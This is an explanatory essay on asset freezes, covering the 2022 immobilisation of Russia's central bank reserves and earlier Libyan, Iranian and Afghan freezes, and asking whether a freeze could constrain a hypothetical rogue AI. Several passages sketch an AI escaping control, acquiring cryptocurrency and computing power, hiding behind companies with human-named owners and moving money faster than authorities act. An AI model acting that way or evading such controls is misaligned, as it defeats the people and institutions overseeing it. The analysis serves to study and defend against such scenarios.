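# Freezing a Rogue AI's Assets: What the 2022 Freeze of Russia's Reserves and Other Sanctions Show

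## What is an asset freeze, and what would it have to do against a rogue AI?

An asset freeze is a legal order that forbids anyone holding an asset to move it or deal in it, but does not change who owns it. American lawyers call this blocking. Governments use freezes against foreign states, companies, armed groups and individuals, usually as part of wider sanctions. A well-known recent case is the freeze of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves in February 2022.

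Some AI safety researchers worry about another kind of target, an AI system that has escaped human control and has money to spend. No government is known to have frozen assets because an AI controlled them. Any judgment about whether a freeze would work against such a system therefore has to rest on precedents with human owners, existing law and argument, which do not carry equal weight.

### An order to the record-keeper

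Most large holdings are entries in an institution's books. A bank deposit is the bank's record of what it owes a customer, and a share or a bond is usually a line in a register or an institution's accounts. The owner spends or sells by asking the institution to change the entry. A government can therefore stop the owner if the institution obeys an order to refuse such requests. It doesn't need power over the owner, who may live abroad and learn of the order only when a payment fails.

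Sanctions law therefore puts the duty to freeze on whoever holds the funds. Under the *UK financial sanctions general guidance*, from the British Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), anyone who possesses or controls the funds must freeze them immediately. The holder does not send them to the government for safekeeping. The ban on "dealing" with the funds covers any use or transfer that would change their amount, location, ownership or destination. It is so broad that banks have asked whether they break it by moving frozen money into a temporary internal account to carry out the freeze. OFSI answers in its *UK Financial Sanctions FAQs* that punishing them would not generally be in the public interest.

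### One order, step by step

Suppose that a foreign official has taken bribes and keeps $1 million in a New York bank. The United States decides to freeze it.

A freeze first needs a legal basis. In the United States this is usually the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, under which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most of its sanctions programmes. As *Checking the President's Sanctions Powers* (Boyle, 2021) describes, the president usually declares a national emergency, invokes the act and issues an executive order that defines the kinds of people the sanctions may target. The order may name the first targets or leave all the naming to OFAC. The act applies only to threats that come at least in substantial part from abroad, one of several legal limits that would matter for an AI.

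The next step is designation, the official naming of the target. A December 2017 order already covers corruption by foreign officials. The *Global Magnitsky Sanctions Regulations* (2024), in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, let the Treasury Secretary designate the official after consulting the Secretary of State and the Attorney General. OFAC adds his name to its public list of blocked persons. The freeze takes effect on actual notice or when the Federal Register, the government's gazette, publishes the name, whichever comes first. Boyle notes that the government does not have to give him a hearing.

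Banks and businesses must then immediately screen their customer records against the list to check whether they hold anything belonging to the target. OFSI gives the example of a firm whose customer has the same name as a listed Syrian general but is fifteen years old and was born in Britain. This is only a name match, and the firm need do nothing more. For a target match, the customer's date and place of birth, nationality, passport number and address must fit as well. Firms must also check for companies that the target owns or controls. In US practice, a company is blocked if listed persons together own at least half of it, even if the company itself is not listed.

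Once the New York bank has its match, it must block the account and hold the $1 million there at a normal commercial rate of interest. It may not let the official borrow against the money. Any later transfer is legally void. So is a court judgment in favour of one of his creditors, unless OFAC licenses it. US rules recognise an earlier transfer only if the holder of the asset had written notice of it, or had acknowledged it in writing, before the freeze, so the official cannot simply claim that he sold the asset last month. A frozen account can still receive money. British rules, for instance, let a bank credit the account with a payment from a third party, provided that the bank freezes the new money too and informs OFSI.

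The bank reports the blocked property to OFAC within ten business days. After that, the property can be released only under an exemption in the rules or a licence. OFAC publishes general licences, which anyone who meets the conditions may use for purposes such as humanitarian work, and grants specific licences case by case. A bank that releases the property without an exemption or licence faces civil and criminal penalties. Boyle reports that banks fear fines and damage to their reputation so much that they stop even payments the rules allow.

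A freeze also forbids others to supply the target. Under US rules, nobody within American jurisdiction may provide funds, goods or services to a blocked person. The official cannot draw on his account, and an American firm may not rent him a server on credit.

### Freezing, seizure and confiscation

The same $1 million example shows how three terms that newspapers often mix up differ. The definitions come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing.

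If the government freezes the money, it stays in the New York bank in the official's name, but he cannot withdraw or transfer it. He could in principle get it all back, with interest, when the freeze ends. If a court seizes the money, the court or another authority takes control of it and may manage it, but the official still owns it. If a court confiscates the money, he permanently loses his rights to it, and ownership normally passes to the state. Freezing and seizure can overlap, since FATF allows a state to take control of frozen property when necessary to keep it from disappearing.

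### Who keeps the books

A custodian is a bank or other institution that holds assets for a client and can therefore obey an order to freeze them. Securities also involve a central securities depository, such as Euroclear in Belgium, which records who holds which securities and settles trades in them. An investor may hold a bond through a local bank, which holds it through a larger bank, which has an account at the depository. An order to any of these institutions can stop the bond from moving, so a government can still freeze it through the depository if the local bank is in a country that ignores the freeze. But the depository's records may show only the larger bank's name, so the government has to know whose bond it is.

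The EU calls its ban on transactions in the Russian central bank's reserves "immobilisation". Bonds held at depositories still pay interest and fall due, but the depositories cannot pass the cash on, so it builds up. Depositories with more than €1 million of these assets must account for that cash separately, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Immobilised Russian assets*.

Correspondent accounts extend a freeze beyond the institutions that hold the target's savings. In correspondent banking, one bank provides services to another, and a large international bank may do this for thousands of others. Suppose a company in Dubai pays a supplier in Singapore in dollars. Neither company's bank is American, but both may keep their dollars in accounts at banks in New York, and the payment runs through those accounts. If either company is on OFAC's list, the New York bank must freeze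 the money or refuse to process the payment. Boyle points out that foreign banks also have a reason to comply, because the US government can cut them off from the American banking system.

Self-custody involves no chain of institutions. The owner of a cryptocurrency such as bitcoin can control it directly with a secret key, a long number that authorises payments, while many computers around the world keep identical copies of the ledger of who has what. OFSI's asset freezes cover cryptoassets, and it requires cryptocurrency exchanges and firms that keep keys for customers to report as banks do. But when the owner alone keeps the key, there is no custodian, so the order can be addressed only to the owner.

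### Rogue AI and loss of control

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own ends outside the control of its developer, its user and the authorities. The broader term, loss of control, has no settled definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves it for cases in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a much lower threshold, requiring only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree and counts a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails as a mild case.

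The strict definition of a rogue AI is the useful one here, because milder cases don't require a freeze. If an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as making payments, with little or no human approval of each step) overspends its budget, its user can cancel the card. A freeze becomes relevant when the people who built and deployed the system can no longer stop it.

Whether a freeze is suitable also depends on the kind of loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts from the same definition and separates adversarial cases, in which a system works against human control, from accidental ones, such as many trading agents together draining a market of cash faster than people can react. Accidental cases call for something like a trading halt, since there is no owner to name. A rogue AI is an adversarial case, where naming an owner at least makes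 sense.

No AI system is known to hold a fortune outside human control, so a rogue AI with assets on the scale that sanctions target is still hypothetical. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. It also said that these abilities were improving and that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Its assessment covers the models of early 2026 and will soon be out of date.

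*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that an AI able to acquire cryptocurrency can in effect acquire resources in general, because cryptocurrency is so easily exchanged for goods and services, including computing power. For this reason, some tests of whether a model could copy itself and survive include setting up a Bitcoin wallet. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, power, production and robots as the things an uncontrolled AI depends on, and does not mention money. The two views are compatible if money is a way to get the items on the list, though perhaps an unnecessary one for a system that can steal them.

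The case for freezing a rogue AI's money rests on constraining it by denying it resources, one of four aims that OFSI gives for financial sanctions. The others are to coerce a target into changing course, to signal disapproval, and to protect stolen assets until they can be returned. Signalling has little point against software, and coercion is doubtful. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence needs an adversary that weighs consequences and adjusts its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that a highly capable uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share those incentives. Gruetzemacher is more hopeful, arguing that a system planning a takeover would face greater uncertainty if containment were credible, and might hold back. Both arguments concern systems that nobody has observed. Constraint depends on neither, because a payment that the bank refuses fails regardless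 of the payer's incentives.

### Attribution, reach and speed

To deny an AI its means, a freeze has to meet three conditions, and failing any one of them is enough to defeat it.

The first is attribution, which means the authorities must establish who or what controls the asset, to the standard that a freeze requires. This was easy for the Russian central bank. An AI has no date of birth or passport, and the account it uses will probably be in the name of a person or a company. Banks must identify the beneficial owner, the person who actually owns or controls the asset, and FATF's definition includes only natural persons. If a bank finds no human being in control of a company, it records the senior manager instead. A company run by an AI could therefore have complete and orderly papers that point to somebody else. British law looks past the papers to some extent, because its test of control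 includes the ability to direct a company, or to use another person's bank account, by any means, but the test still begins with a designated person.

A freeze's reach is the share of the owner's assets held by institutions that must obey the freezing governments or will choose to. American rules bind US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, everyone inside the country, and US companies, including their foreign branches. The US blocking rule is also worded to cover property that later comes into an American's possession, so money can be frozen months after the order. British rules also apply to British nationals and companies abroad. Assets are harder to reach at foreign banks that aren't bound by these rules but have their own reasons to cooperate, harder still at foreign banks without such reasons, and hardest in self-custody, where the owner holds them directly.

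A freeze order must arrive before the money leaves. FATF wants states to act "without delay" on a designation by the UN Security Council, ideally within hours, because the funds might otherwise be moved. The British government aims to put new names on its list within one working day. These targets were set for human opponents, who also need time to notice and react. Software can send a payment as soon as it detects a threat, and Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. The rule that voids later transfers helps only while the money remains with someone a court can reach.

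Attribution takes time, which delays a freeze. American law partly addresses this by letting the government block property while it is still investigating. OFAC can also send a written order about specific property directly to the institution that holds it. Such an order may rest on weaker evidence, and if it is mistaken, it harms the customer whose account was blocked.

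## How were Russia's central bank reserves frozen in 2022, and how much was caught?

A central bank keeps foreign reserves to buy its own currency when the price falls and to help the country pay for imports in a crisis. In February 2022 the Central Bank of Russia had about $630 billion in foreign reserves. Such reserves mostly sit in accounts at foreign institutions, as VoxEU's *Russian sanctions* explains, so foreign governments could block them by giving orders to those institutions. They did so within four days of the invasion of Ukraine, having worked on sanctions for the three months before it.

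### What was ready before the invasion

According to the Financial Times' *The New Era of Financial Warfare* (2022), planning for sanctions began in November 2021, when Western intelligence saw Russian forces massing on the Ukrainian border. President Biden asked his Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, to draw up options. From then on, senior American officials spent 10 to 15 hours a week on secure calls with the EU and its member states. Most of this work concerned which Russian banks to cut off from Swift, the messaging network that banks use to arrange international payments.

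Accounts differ on how much planning preceded the freeze. The Japan Times (2023) reports that the team of Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had a plan and kept it secret for fear of Russian intelligence. CNAS's *How America Wasted Its Most Powerful Economic Weapon* (2025), an extract from an essay by former State Department official Edward Fishman, describes the option as so extreme that nobody on either side of the Atlantic had examined it thoroughly. Both can be true if a few people in the White House had the idea ready but the allies had not agreed to it. Daleep Singh, who led the sanctions work at the White House, supports this reading in a speech published by Brookings (2024), where he recalled that as the tanks crossed the border it was "no sure thing" that partners would join in severe sanctions.

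### From Thursday to Monday

Russia invaded on Thursday 24 February. Within hours Chrystia Freeland, Canada's finance minister, sent Washington a written proposal for action against the Russian central bank, and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau raised it with the other G7 leaders the same day. That night President Zelensky told EU leaders at a summit, by video, that they might not see him again. Singh says this call produced the will to act. At the summit the Italian prime minister, Mario Draghi, argued that Russia could use its reserves to soften the effect of every other sanction.

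On Friday 25 February, Singh wanted to go ahead with the freeze, and his European counterparts told him their governments would follow if the White House acted. Yellen hesitated because she feared that other countries would stop keeping their reserves in dollars if they saw that the United States could block them.

On Saturday 26 February, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spent the day on the phone to allied governments while Yellen went through the details. The Europeans worried that Moscow would hear of the plan, so von der Leyen asked Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, to settle the matter with Yellen directly. He did, and the allies announced the measure at 5 p.m. in Washington. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures* (2022), which the leaders of France, Germany, Italy, Britain, Canada and the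 United States also signed, committed them to act "within the coming days" to stop the Russian central bank from using its reserves to blunt their sanctions. The statement itself placed no legal obligation on banks.

Japan joined the Western sanctions pledge on Sunday 27 February, according to US Trade Monitor's *Western countries pledge sanctions related to SWIFT & Russia's Central Bank* (2022). The announcement had surprised British Treasury officials, who worked through the weekend on their own rules.

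On Monday 28 February, the EU and the United States issued their legal acts. Britain announced in its *UK Statement on Further Economic Sanctions Targeted at the Central Bank* that it intended to ban transactions with the Russian central bank and would immediately take the necessary steps. That morning, the City of London therefore had a clear warning from the Chancellor and the Governor of the Bank of England, but the ban was not yet in place.

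The allies announced the freeze before they had the legal power to impose it. This worked because it was a weekend. The London markets did not open until 7 a.m. on Monday, 33 hours after the announcement, and the Russian central bank had little opportunity to sell anything before then. An EU official told the Financial Times that Moscow was reportedly already placing orders, and that the rules had to be ready by the opening so that banks would not execute those orders.

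The freeze had an effect the same day. The Russian central bank had spent $1 billion supporting the rouble on the day of the invasion. On Monday its governor, Elvira Nabiullina, said that the restrictions on its dollars and euros had kept it from intervening at all, according to Central Banking's *Sanctions prevent Bank of Russia FX interventions*. She raised the bank's main interest rate to 20% instead.

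### Two short legal texts

Brussels and Washington both had existing legal regimes they could use that weekend. The EU had a regulation on Russia from July 2014, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/334* (2022) added three paragraphs on the reserves to it. These paragraphs ban transactions related to managing the central bank's reserves and assets, including transactions with anyone acting on its behalf or at its direction. National authorities may allow an exception if it is strictly necessary for financial stability. The amendment took effect the day it was published.

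The United States acted through Directive 4, issued under an executive order it was already using against Russia. The directive forbids Americans to take part in any transaction involving the central bank, the finance ministry or the National Wealth Fund, a state savings fund. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia* (2022) says this "effectively immobilizes" any assets the central bank holds in the United States or with American institutions anywhere. The directive is formally narrower than the full blocking that the Treasury applied the same day to another state fund, the Russian Direct Investment Fund, but the difference hardly matters for money in an account, because withdrawing it requires a transaction.

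The government had given banks and investors more time with its other measures. On 24 February it issued Directives 2 and 3, which restricted certain Russian banks' accounts and new borrowing, but they did not take effect until 26 March (Federal Register, 2022). A month's notice would have let the central bank empty its accounts.

The texts name an owner and forbid everyone under the governments' authority to deal with it. They don't mention account numbers, custodians or amounts, so the allies could freeze money that they had not located. *Historical Freeze of Russia's Central Bank Reserves*, written that Monday by the financial research firm Exante Data, tried to work out which central banks held Russia's deposits. It compared monthly changes in the deposits that Russia reported with changes in foreign deposits at the major central banks. The best match was with the euro area's central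 banks, with a correlation of 0.65, which is suggestive but far from proof. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, told the firm that if it had any such deposits, they were now frozen.

The original US directive did not require holders of the assets to report them. OFAC's *Directive 4 (as Amended) Under Executive Order 14024* added that requirement in May 2023, with the first reports due by 18 June, almost sixteen months after the freeze. A freeze can therefore come before any search for the assets, provided that the owner's name is known and institutions can recognise it in their own books.

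### How bonds became blocked cash at Euroclear

Most of the frozen money was in bonds, and most of those were held at Euroclear. The Russian central bank could no longer sell the bonds, but they still fell due, and the repayments built up as cash. *Resolving Accountability Over Russian State Assets* (2025), a report from the New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, follows a Canadian government bond through this process.

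Until the bond matures, Canada owes money to the Russian central bank, and Euroclear holds the bond and collects the interest. When it matures, Canada settles its debt by paying the full amount in Canadian dollars into Euroclear's account at a bank in Canada. The Canadian bank then owes the money to Euroclear, and Euroclear owes the same sum to the Russian central bank. Normally, the central bank would almost immediately tell Euroclear to buy another bond or send the money elsewhere. The sanctions prohibit Euroclear from carrying out such an instruction, so the cash stays in the account.

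As this happened across the whole portfolio, most of the Russian assets at Euroclear became cash. In February 2022 Euroclear had about €23 billion in its cash accounts. By the end of September 2024 it had €176 billion in cash from Russian assets alone, out of €197 billion in Russian assets. About 65% of that cash was in euros, 17% in pounds, 8% in Canadian dollars and 7% in US dollars, with small amounts in Australian and Singapore dollars.

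The shift into cash also made the owner harder to identify. The account in Canada is in Euroclear's name, and the New Lines Institute thinks it likely that Russian money there is mixed with that of Euroclear's other customers. The Canadian bank may not know that it holds any Russian money, though Euroclear knows the exact amount. The freeze therefore depends on one institution, Euroclear, which knows the customer and obeys the order, because the banks holding the cash may be unable to identify Russia's share.

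### Why nobody can say exactly how much

The usual estimate of the frozen reserves is about $300 billion. Singh gave that figure to the US Senate in *Statement by Daleep Singh* (2023), and governments and journalists have repeated it since. But the New Lines Institute found in January 2025 that no definitive public accounting existed. It tried to build one from Euroclear's results, scattered government statements and the Russian central bank's annual report, which listed the currencies of its reserves at the end of 2021.

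| Currency | Russian central bank's holdings, end of 2021 ($bn) | Frozen holdings that New Lines Institute could identify ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Euro | 204.4 | 165.1 |
| US dollar | 66.8 | 19.1 to 40.2 |
| Pound sterling | 37.6 | 34.3 |
| Yen | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| Canadian dollar | 17.2 | 16.1 |
| Australian dollar | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Singapore dollar | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Total | 362.7 | 269.7 to 290.5 |

All amounts use the exchange rates of 30 September 2024. At the original rates, the total for 2021 was $376.3 billion. The difference of almost $14 billion comes entirely from currency movements.

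The largest amount in any one country is the $131 billion in euros held at Euroclear in Belgium. France has reported the equivalent of $25.5 billion and Switzerland $8.6 billion. Britain as well as Belgium has authority over Euroclear's pounds, worth about $34 billion, because they are in accounts at British banks. For the same reason, Canada has authority over Euroclear's Canadian dollars and the United States over its US dollars. Estimates that sort assets by custodian therefore place all of Euroclear's holdings in Belgium, while estimates that sort by currency spread them over half a dozen countries.

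Some of these entries are less reliable than they look. Japan has published nothing, so the yen figure is Russia's own from before the war. The upper figure for US dollars includes $20.8 billion that the New Lines Institute infers was in Japan. The United States has disclosed about $5 billion directly and classified its full total. Britain has required firms to report Russian state assets since December 2023 but hasn't published the results. When a Canadian member of parliament asked about the money in Canada, the finance ministry replied that the details were "a commercial confidence of Euroclear".

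Even the largest entry, the Russian central bank's assets at Euroclear, is uncertain. Euroclear said that a 0.25-percentage-point cut in euro interest rates would reduce its income from the Russian assets by €51 million a quarter, or €204 million a year. That implies €81.6 billion in euros (€204 million divided by 0.0025), well below the New Lines Institute's count of €117 billion. If the lower figure is right and euros are 65% of the total, the Russian central bank has about €125 billion at Euroclear, not €180 billion, and the identified total falls by some $60 billion. The institute mentions this in a note as a very conservative reading.

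No one can find $72 billion to $93 billion of the reserves that Russia reported. France is the most striking case. The Russian central bank reported about €70 billion there at the end of 2021, but in April 2022 the French finance minister said that France had immobilised €22.8 billion. Russia may have moved the rest in the two months before the invasion, or the two figures may count different things, since a French bond held at Euroclear in Belgium could be counted as French in one and Belgian in the other. The New Lines Institute lists several possible destinations for the missing money, including Russia and China, and doesn't choose between them.

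### The share caught

If $300 billion is right, the freeze caught about 48% of Russia's $630 billion in reserves, or 47% if the reserves were $643 billion, as the Financial Times reports. The share is 43% to 46% if we count only the assets the New Lines Institute could identify, and about a third on the very conservative reading of Euroclear's figures.

Russia held about $376 billion, or 60% of its reserves, in the currencies in the table. The governments froze about 80% of that amount, which is 48% of Russia's total reserves. They therefore froze most of what they could reach, and the main limit on the freeze was how much Russia kept elsewhere.

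This also explains why the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a research group on central banks cited by the Financial Times, gave a higher estimate. It put the share of reserves "neutralised" by the sanctions at around two-thirds, which is close to everything except gold and Chinese currency. That estimate measures what Russia could no longer use, whereas the $300 billion is what institutions in the sanctioning countries hold.

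### What escaped

Gold was the largest item, at about $130 billion, or a fifth of the reserves. All of it was in vaults inside Russia, so no foreign institution could be ordered to freeze it. But Russia could not spend gold directly, and the sanctions barred American and European buyers from dealing with the central bank. Nabiullina said on 28 February, in *Statement by Bank of Russia Governor Elvira Nabiullina* (2022), that the sanctions had limited the use of gold as well as foreign currency.

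About 13% of the reserves, some $80 billion, was in Chinese renminbi, according to a New Yorker article that Low (2022) reposted on a blog. China did not join the sanctions, and Exante Data judged that Russia could still access these assets. But they were a poor substitute for dollars. Wally Adeyemo, the deputy US Treasury Secretary, told the Financial Times that the allies knew Russia "couldn't find another convertible currency" to get round the freeze.

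The allies also let Russia keep earning money from energy exports, its largest source of new income, because Europe depended on Russian energy. The US Treasury issued a licence for energy payments involving the central bank on the same day as the ban. Fishman puts Russia's oil export revenue for 2022 at $220 billion, almost three-quarters of the amount the allies had frozen.

Russia had also moved much of its money out of dollars before the war, but this protected it less than it had hoped. In 2018 it sold most of its US Treasury bonds, and the share of euros and gold in its reserves rose. By the end of 2021 its reported dollar holdings were $67 billion, only about 11% of its reserves. Zoltan Pozsar, then an analyst at Credit Suisse, suspected that financial swaps concealed a larger dollar exposure. If the United States had acted alone and blocked only dollars, it might have caught little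 more than a tenth of the reserves. The joint freeze added about three times as much in euros. It depended on that weekend's phone calls, and in particular on Europe's willingness to block the assets that Russia had bought as protection against the United States.

### Why it was an easy case

The reserves were easy to attribute because Russia's central bank was a public institution with accounts in its own name. It also published a yearly breakdown of its reserves by currency and country. Banks that received the order did not have to trace ownership through shell companies or match dates of birth.

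The money was also concentrated enough for a few dozen compliance departments to carry out the freeze. If the New Lines Institute's main estimate is right, Euroclear alone held about two-thirds of the $300 billion. Much of the rest was with central banks and large commercial banks, all supervised by the governments that imposed the freeze and used to following sanctions rules.

The holdings were also too large to move quickly. Exante Data estimates that about $300 billion of the reserves was in securities and $160 billion in deposits. An owner can transfer a deposit in a day, but selling that many bonds takes longer and attracts attention, and the proceeds still have to go to a bank somewhere. If Russia moved tens of billions out of France, it seems to have needed weeks. A holder of $10 million would face none of these obstacles.

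### Why Russia left so much exposed

Russia had been preparing for sanctions since it annexed Crimea in 2014. Over the following years it increased its reserves from $368 billion to $630 billion, according to *Banks are stopping Putin from tapping a $630 billion war chest* (Gordon, 2022). Commentators called this "Fortress Russia". Yet more than half of the reserves were in the currencies of countries that would oppose an invasion.

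Russia kept reserves in Western currencies partly because reserves have to be usable. To support the rouble, its central bank has to sell currencies that others want to buy, and no currency outside the Western alliance had markets of comparable size. Russia could have protected more of its money by holding it as gold at home, but it would then have had less to spend in an ordinary financial crisis.

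The Kremlin also seems not to have expected the freeze. The United States had sanctioned the central banks of Iran, Venezuela and North Korea before, but these countries were already largely cut off from world trade. Two weeks after the invasion, Fishman told Varadarajan (2022), in *The West's Economic War Plan Against Russia*, that he thought Moscow had considered its central bank "too big to sanction". He traced this confidence to 2014, when European leaders were alarmed by the damage their own sanctions were doing and settled for a ceasefire. Singh, too, told the Senate that the freeze came "apparently to Putin's surprise". These are the inferences of Western officials and commentators, and no Russian record of the decision is public. But in early February it was reasonable to assume there would be no freeze, since the allies had not yet agreed on one themselves.

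Fishman regards the surprise as a failure, since a credible threat might have prevented the invasion. But it would also have given Russia a reason to move the money. If sceptics about deterrence are right that a rogue AI could not be deterred anyway, governments would lose little by keeping their plans secret. However, they could not count on the same surprise. Exante Data pointed out on the first day of the freeze that other countries, above all China, had now seen that their reserves were less safe than they had assumed, and could start to move them.

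## How quickly have governments frozen other large holdings?

The allies froze the Russian central bank's reserves four days after the invasion of Ukraine, but they had been preparing sanctions for three months. The freezes of Libyan assets in 2011, Iranian assets in 1979 and Afghan assets in 2021 show how quickly governments acted with different amounts of preparation. Each time, a government had to decide on a freeze and put it into law, and banks had to find the accounts. Until the banks found them, the owner could still try to move the money.

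### Libya: from Friday evening to Monday

In February 2011 Libya's leader, Muammar Qadhafi, violently put down protests against his rule. *United States Imposes Sanctions on Qadhafi Family and the Libyan Government* (2011), a client note from the law firm Holland & Knight, cites estimates that Libya had more than $100 billion in foreign reserves and $30 billion in the Libyan Investment Authority, the state's investment fund. American officials were already trying to locate the government's money abroad. According to the note, they held off on freezing it partly because they wanted embassy staff and other Americans out of Libya first.

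On Thursday 24 February, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, told American banks to watch for increased movements of money connected with the crisis (*Guidance to Financial Institutions on Recent Events in Libya*, 2011). On Friday the White House press secretary said officials were finalising sanctions. Anyone in Tripoli who followed the news therefore had about a day's warning.

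President Obama issued the order a few hours after that briefing. It took effect at 8 p.m. in Washington (Obama, 2011), when the Federal Reserve's system for large dollar transfers had already closed for the weekend. There was no grace period. A bank needed a licence even to complete a transaction it had started before 8 p.m., according to vLex's *Obama Bans Transactions With Libyan Government And Its Controlled Entities*.

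On Monday 28 February the Treasury announced that banks had blocked at least $30 billion, the most blocked under any US sanctions programme up to then. The fullest account is the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Libyan Sanctions Case Study* (2015), an audit that criticises OFAC's record-keeping but agrees with OFAC officials that the Libyan freeze was an extraordinary success.

### How the banks found the money

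The order covered the Libyan government, its agencies and every entity it controlled, as well as Qadhafi, his family and senior members of his regime. A bank could quickly find an account in the name of the Central Bank of Libya, but had much more difficulty knowing which companies the Libyan state controlled. The law firm Holland & Knight thought the order probably covered the national oil company and its many subsidiaries, an airline, a business aviation firm and a shipping line, but the U.S. government had not given banks a complete list.

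Compliance officers at more than a dozen banks spent the weekend compiling a list of Libyan entities by phone and email. They started from American sanctions lists that had lapsed in 2004, and added names from databases of political figures and the codes that identify banks in international transfers. By the end of Sunday they had nearly 200 entities. Such cooperation between competing banks is rare. The effort also depended on luck, because the United States had sanctioned Libya for about two decades and the old lists still existed. If an AI system had set up its own companies last month, neither it nor the companies would be on any old list.

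Most of the $30 billion may not have depended on the list. An opinion column in The Washington Times (2011) cites a Washington Post interview with Stuart Levey, who had just left his job in charge of sanctions at the Treasury. Levey indicated that the holdings were mainly in one bank, which he would not name. Ted Truman of the Peterson Institute, an economics research centre, was among those who suggested it was the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. This evidence is second-hand, and the column also speculates about Libya buying up American infrastructure. CBS News' *Feds* reported that the Treasury refused to say how many institutions held the money.

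A leaked diplomatic cable gives the claim some support. Sweet (2011), in *U.S. freezes $30 billion of Libyan assets*, reports that in January 2010 Libyan officials spoke of $32 billion in American banks, with each bank handling $300 million to $500 million. Even at $500 million each, Libya would have needed 64 banks. A few banks probably managed sums of that size while most of the money was somewhere else, perhaps in one large account. If so, a single compliance department could have frozen most of it in minutes.

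The Treasury seems not to have known how much the freeze would cover. Officials had expected to find about $100 million, according to the same Washington Times column. As with Russia, the Treasury didn't need to know the amount beforehand, because the banks searched their own records.

David Cohen, the Treasury official in charge of financial intelligence, said there was no evidence that Qadhafi or his officials had tried to withdraw the money. The Libyan case therefore shows how fast banks can block an account, but not whether they can act faster than an owner who is trying to withdraw the money.

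### Europe took longer

The UN Security Council ordered a freeze on Saturday 26 February, but only for Qadhafi and five other people. The EU followed on Monday with its own list of individuals. Neither measure named the Libyan central bank.

The EU added the Libyan Investment Authority to its asset freeze in a regulation dated 10 March (Council of the European Union, 2011), thirteen days after the American order. The UN listed it a week later, on 17 March (Official Journal of the European Union, 2011). The EU's freeze was narrower than the American one. The EU added five bodies, including the central bank and the Investment Authority, but left out other state-owned companies (Cleary Gottlieb, *EU Extends Libyan Asset Freeze to Key Financial Entities*).

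The American order was broad and came quickly, but banks had to work out for themselves whom it covered. The EU gave banks names, but for almost two weeks no EU measure named the institutions that held most of the Libyan state's money. This gave Libyan officials time to move the money, but they do not seem to have emptied the accounts. By August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LIBYA* (2011), Germany had blocked €7.3 billion, the Netherlands €3 billion and Britain about £12 billion.

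### Counting took months

American banks had ten business days to report what they had blocked. By the first Monday, three days after the freeze, they had reported at least $30 billion, roughly four-fifths of the total of about $38 billion reached by 25 November. Banks may have found the rest later or been slow to report it, or the money may have arrived later.

OFAC could not easily tell whether a report had arrived late, because it did not record when reports arrived. The Treasury Office of Inspector General examined 284 reports that OFAC had entered in its database more than 30 days after the bank acted. For 175 of them, the auditors couldn't establish when OFAC had received the report. Among the other 109, they found 25 that seemed to have arrived late, including one that arrived 273 days after the bank acted. OFAC reviewed these 25 and accepted that 12 were late, or 11% of the 109. Ten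 of the others had been sent to a wrong email address, and OFAC received them more than 250 days after the banks had blocked the assets.

The auditors had picked reports that were slow to reach the database, so the 11% is not the rate for the whole programme. A late report also does not mean a late freeze, because the bank had already blocked the money. But investigators cannot use a report to look for the owner's other accounts until it arrives. This delay matters more when the owner is hiding behind several names than when the owner is a central bank.

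The United States released most of the money almost as soon as Libya had a new government that it recognised. By December 2011 OFAC had authorised the release of more than $30 billion. About $3 billion, mostly belonging to the Libyan Investment Authority, stayed blocked. The UN's freeze on the fund was still in force in 2025, though the Security Council had allowed the fund to reinvest some of its assets (International Crisis Group, 2025).

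### Iran: a freeze triggered by a threat

On 4 November 1979, several hundred militants overran the American embassy in Tehran and took 63 Americans hostage, according to a Justice Department account. Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, Iran's acting foreign and finance minister, then threatened to withdraw the country's money from American banks, which prompted President Carter to freeze Iran's official assets on 14 November. One history of the crisis dates the threat to 13 November, which would mean the freeze came within about a day.

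The White House's *Blocking Iranian Government Property Announcement on the President's Action* (1979) gave Iran's expected withdrawal of its funds as the reason for the order. The stated purpose was to ensure that Americans with claims on Iran could be paid. In a later message to Congress, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Economic Sanctions Against Iran*, Carter said Iran had also threatened to repudiate its debts and to refuse dollars for its oil.

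The government reacted so quickly because officials had planned the freeze beforehand. In 1981 the chairman of the House banking committee, Fernand St Germain, confirmed that plans to freeze Iran's assets if it threatened to withdraw them existed before the hostage crisis.

The White House said on the day of the freeze that it could not determine how much money was involved. The Treasury's early estimate was about $5 billion, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, which also describes officials as having few ready answers to questions about the order. Robert Carswell, deputy Treasury secretary at the time, puts the final figure at more than $12 billion in *Economic Sanctions and the Iran Experience*. He had good access to the facts, but also a reason to present the freeze as a success.

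The order covered deposits at American banks' foreign branches and subsidiaries as well as those inside the United States, so Iran could not protect its dollars by keeping them at, for example, the London branch of a New York bank. It would have had to move them to a non-American bank, as it was threatening to do.

### Afghanistan: money stuck before the order

When the Taliban completed their takeover of Afghanistan in August 2021, the country's central bank, Da Afghanistan Bank, had about $7 billion at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Within days the Biden administration said it would not let the Taliban have the money, but it did not issue a formal blocking order until 11 February 2022, almost six months later.

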